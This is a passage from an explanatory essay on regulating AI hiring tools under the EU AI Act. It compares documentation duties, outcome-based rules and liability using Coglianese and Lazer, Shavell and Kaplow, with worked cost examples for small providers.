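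Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) when such rules work. If a regulator can measure the outcome, it can require the outcome and leave the method to the firm. If firms are similar, it can prescribe a method. If firms differ and the outcome is hard to measure, it can require them to plan and document their own precautions. It is easy to measure the CV tool's shortlisting rates, but hard to measure whether it picks the people who would do the job best. Requiring certain results could therefore replace some descriptions of bias testing, but not the whole file.

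Test results also don't show why a tool fails. An authority that sees a failing ratio of 0.7 needs information on the training data to find the cause. Providers may also adjust a tool to pass the test without making it fairer to groups the test omits, such as older or disabled applicants, whom New York's audits don't cover.

### Relying on liability

Under a pure liability regime, the company would write whatever it liked and pay compensation if its tool harmed someone. Careful providers would avoid nearly all the compulsory paperwork. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares the two approaches on four points, which give a mixed answer for the CV tool:

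- **Knowledge.** The company knows its tool better than any authority does, so it can choose sensible precautions itself. This favours liability.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only when someone brings a claim, whereas every provider has to write a file. This also favours liability.
- **Ability to pay.** A company with a turnover of €2 million may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. This favours rules before the sale.
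- **The chance of a claim.** Rejected applicants rarely learn why the tool scored them low, and each loses too little to make a lawsuit attractive. This strongly favours rules before the sale.

Suppose that the tool wrongly costs 1,000 applicants €5,000 each and that 1% of them win compensation:

*1,000 × €5,000 × 1% = €50,000*

A company that expects to pay only €50,000 for €5 million of harm has little financial reason to spend more than €50,000 on preventing it. Liability would work better for a medical device that injures identifiable patients and whose maker has insurance.

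EU law currently gives rejected job applicants little help against the provider. The revised product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Applicants can still sue an employer for discrimination, but abolishing the documentation would remove evidence they may need.

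### Why small firms may prefer a list

Replacing nine headings with a flexible rule may not save a small company money. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow points out that a precise rule costs more to write than a vague one but less to interpret each time somebody applies it. A precise rule is therefore cheaper when many people face the same situation.

Suppose 500 small providers each pay €3,000 for legal advice on what "appropriately accurate" requires, for a total of €1.5 million. If the Commission instead spends €500,000 on a detailed list that each provider can follow at a cost of €500, the total is €750,000. A corporation with its own lawyers may still prefer the vague rule, because it can argue for the cheapest interpretation.

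The German AI Association wants lighter duties for small firms. It also wants concrete benchmarks and examples for each sector, because generic guidance would leave companies as uncertain as before. It cites a small legal technology company that faces about a thousand pages of applicable rules and can't study them all.

Kaplow's argument assumes that the situations a rule covers are similar. A list written for CV screening could specify the groups to test, the size of the test and the wording of the warning. Annex IV uses the same nine headings for CV tools, exam scoring and border control, so providers pay to complete a list and still have to interpret it. Separate lists for common uses would give small firms more certainty, and providers with unusual products could still use their own tests to show that they achieve the same result.
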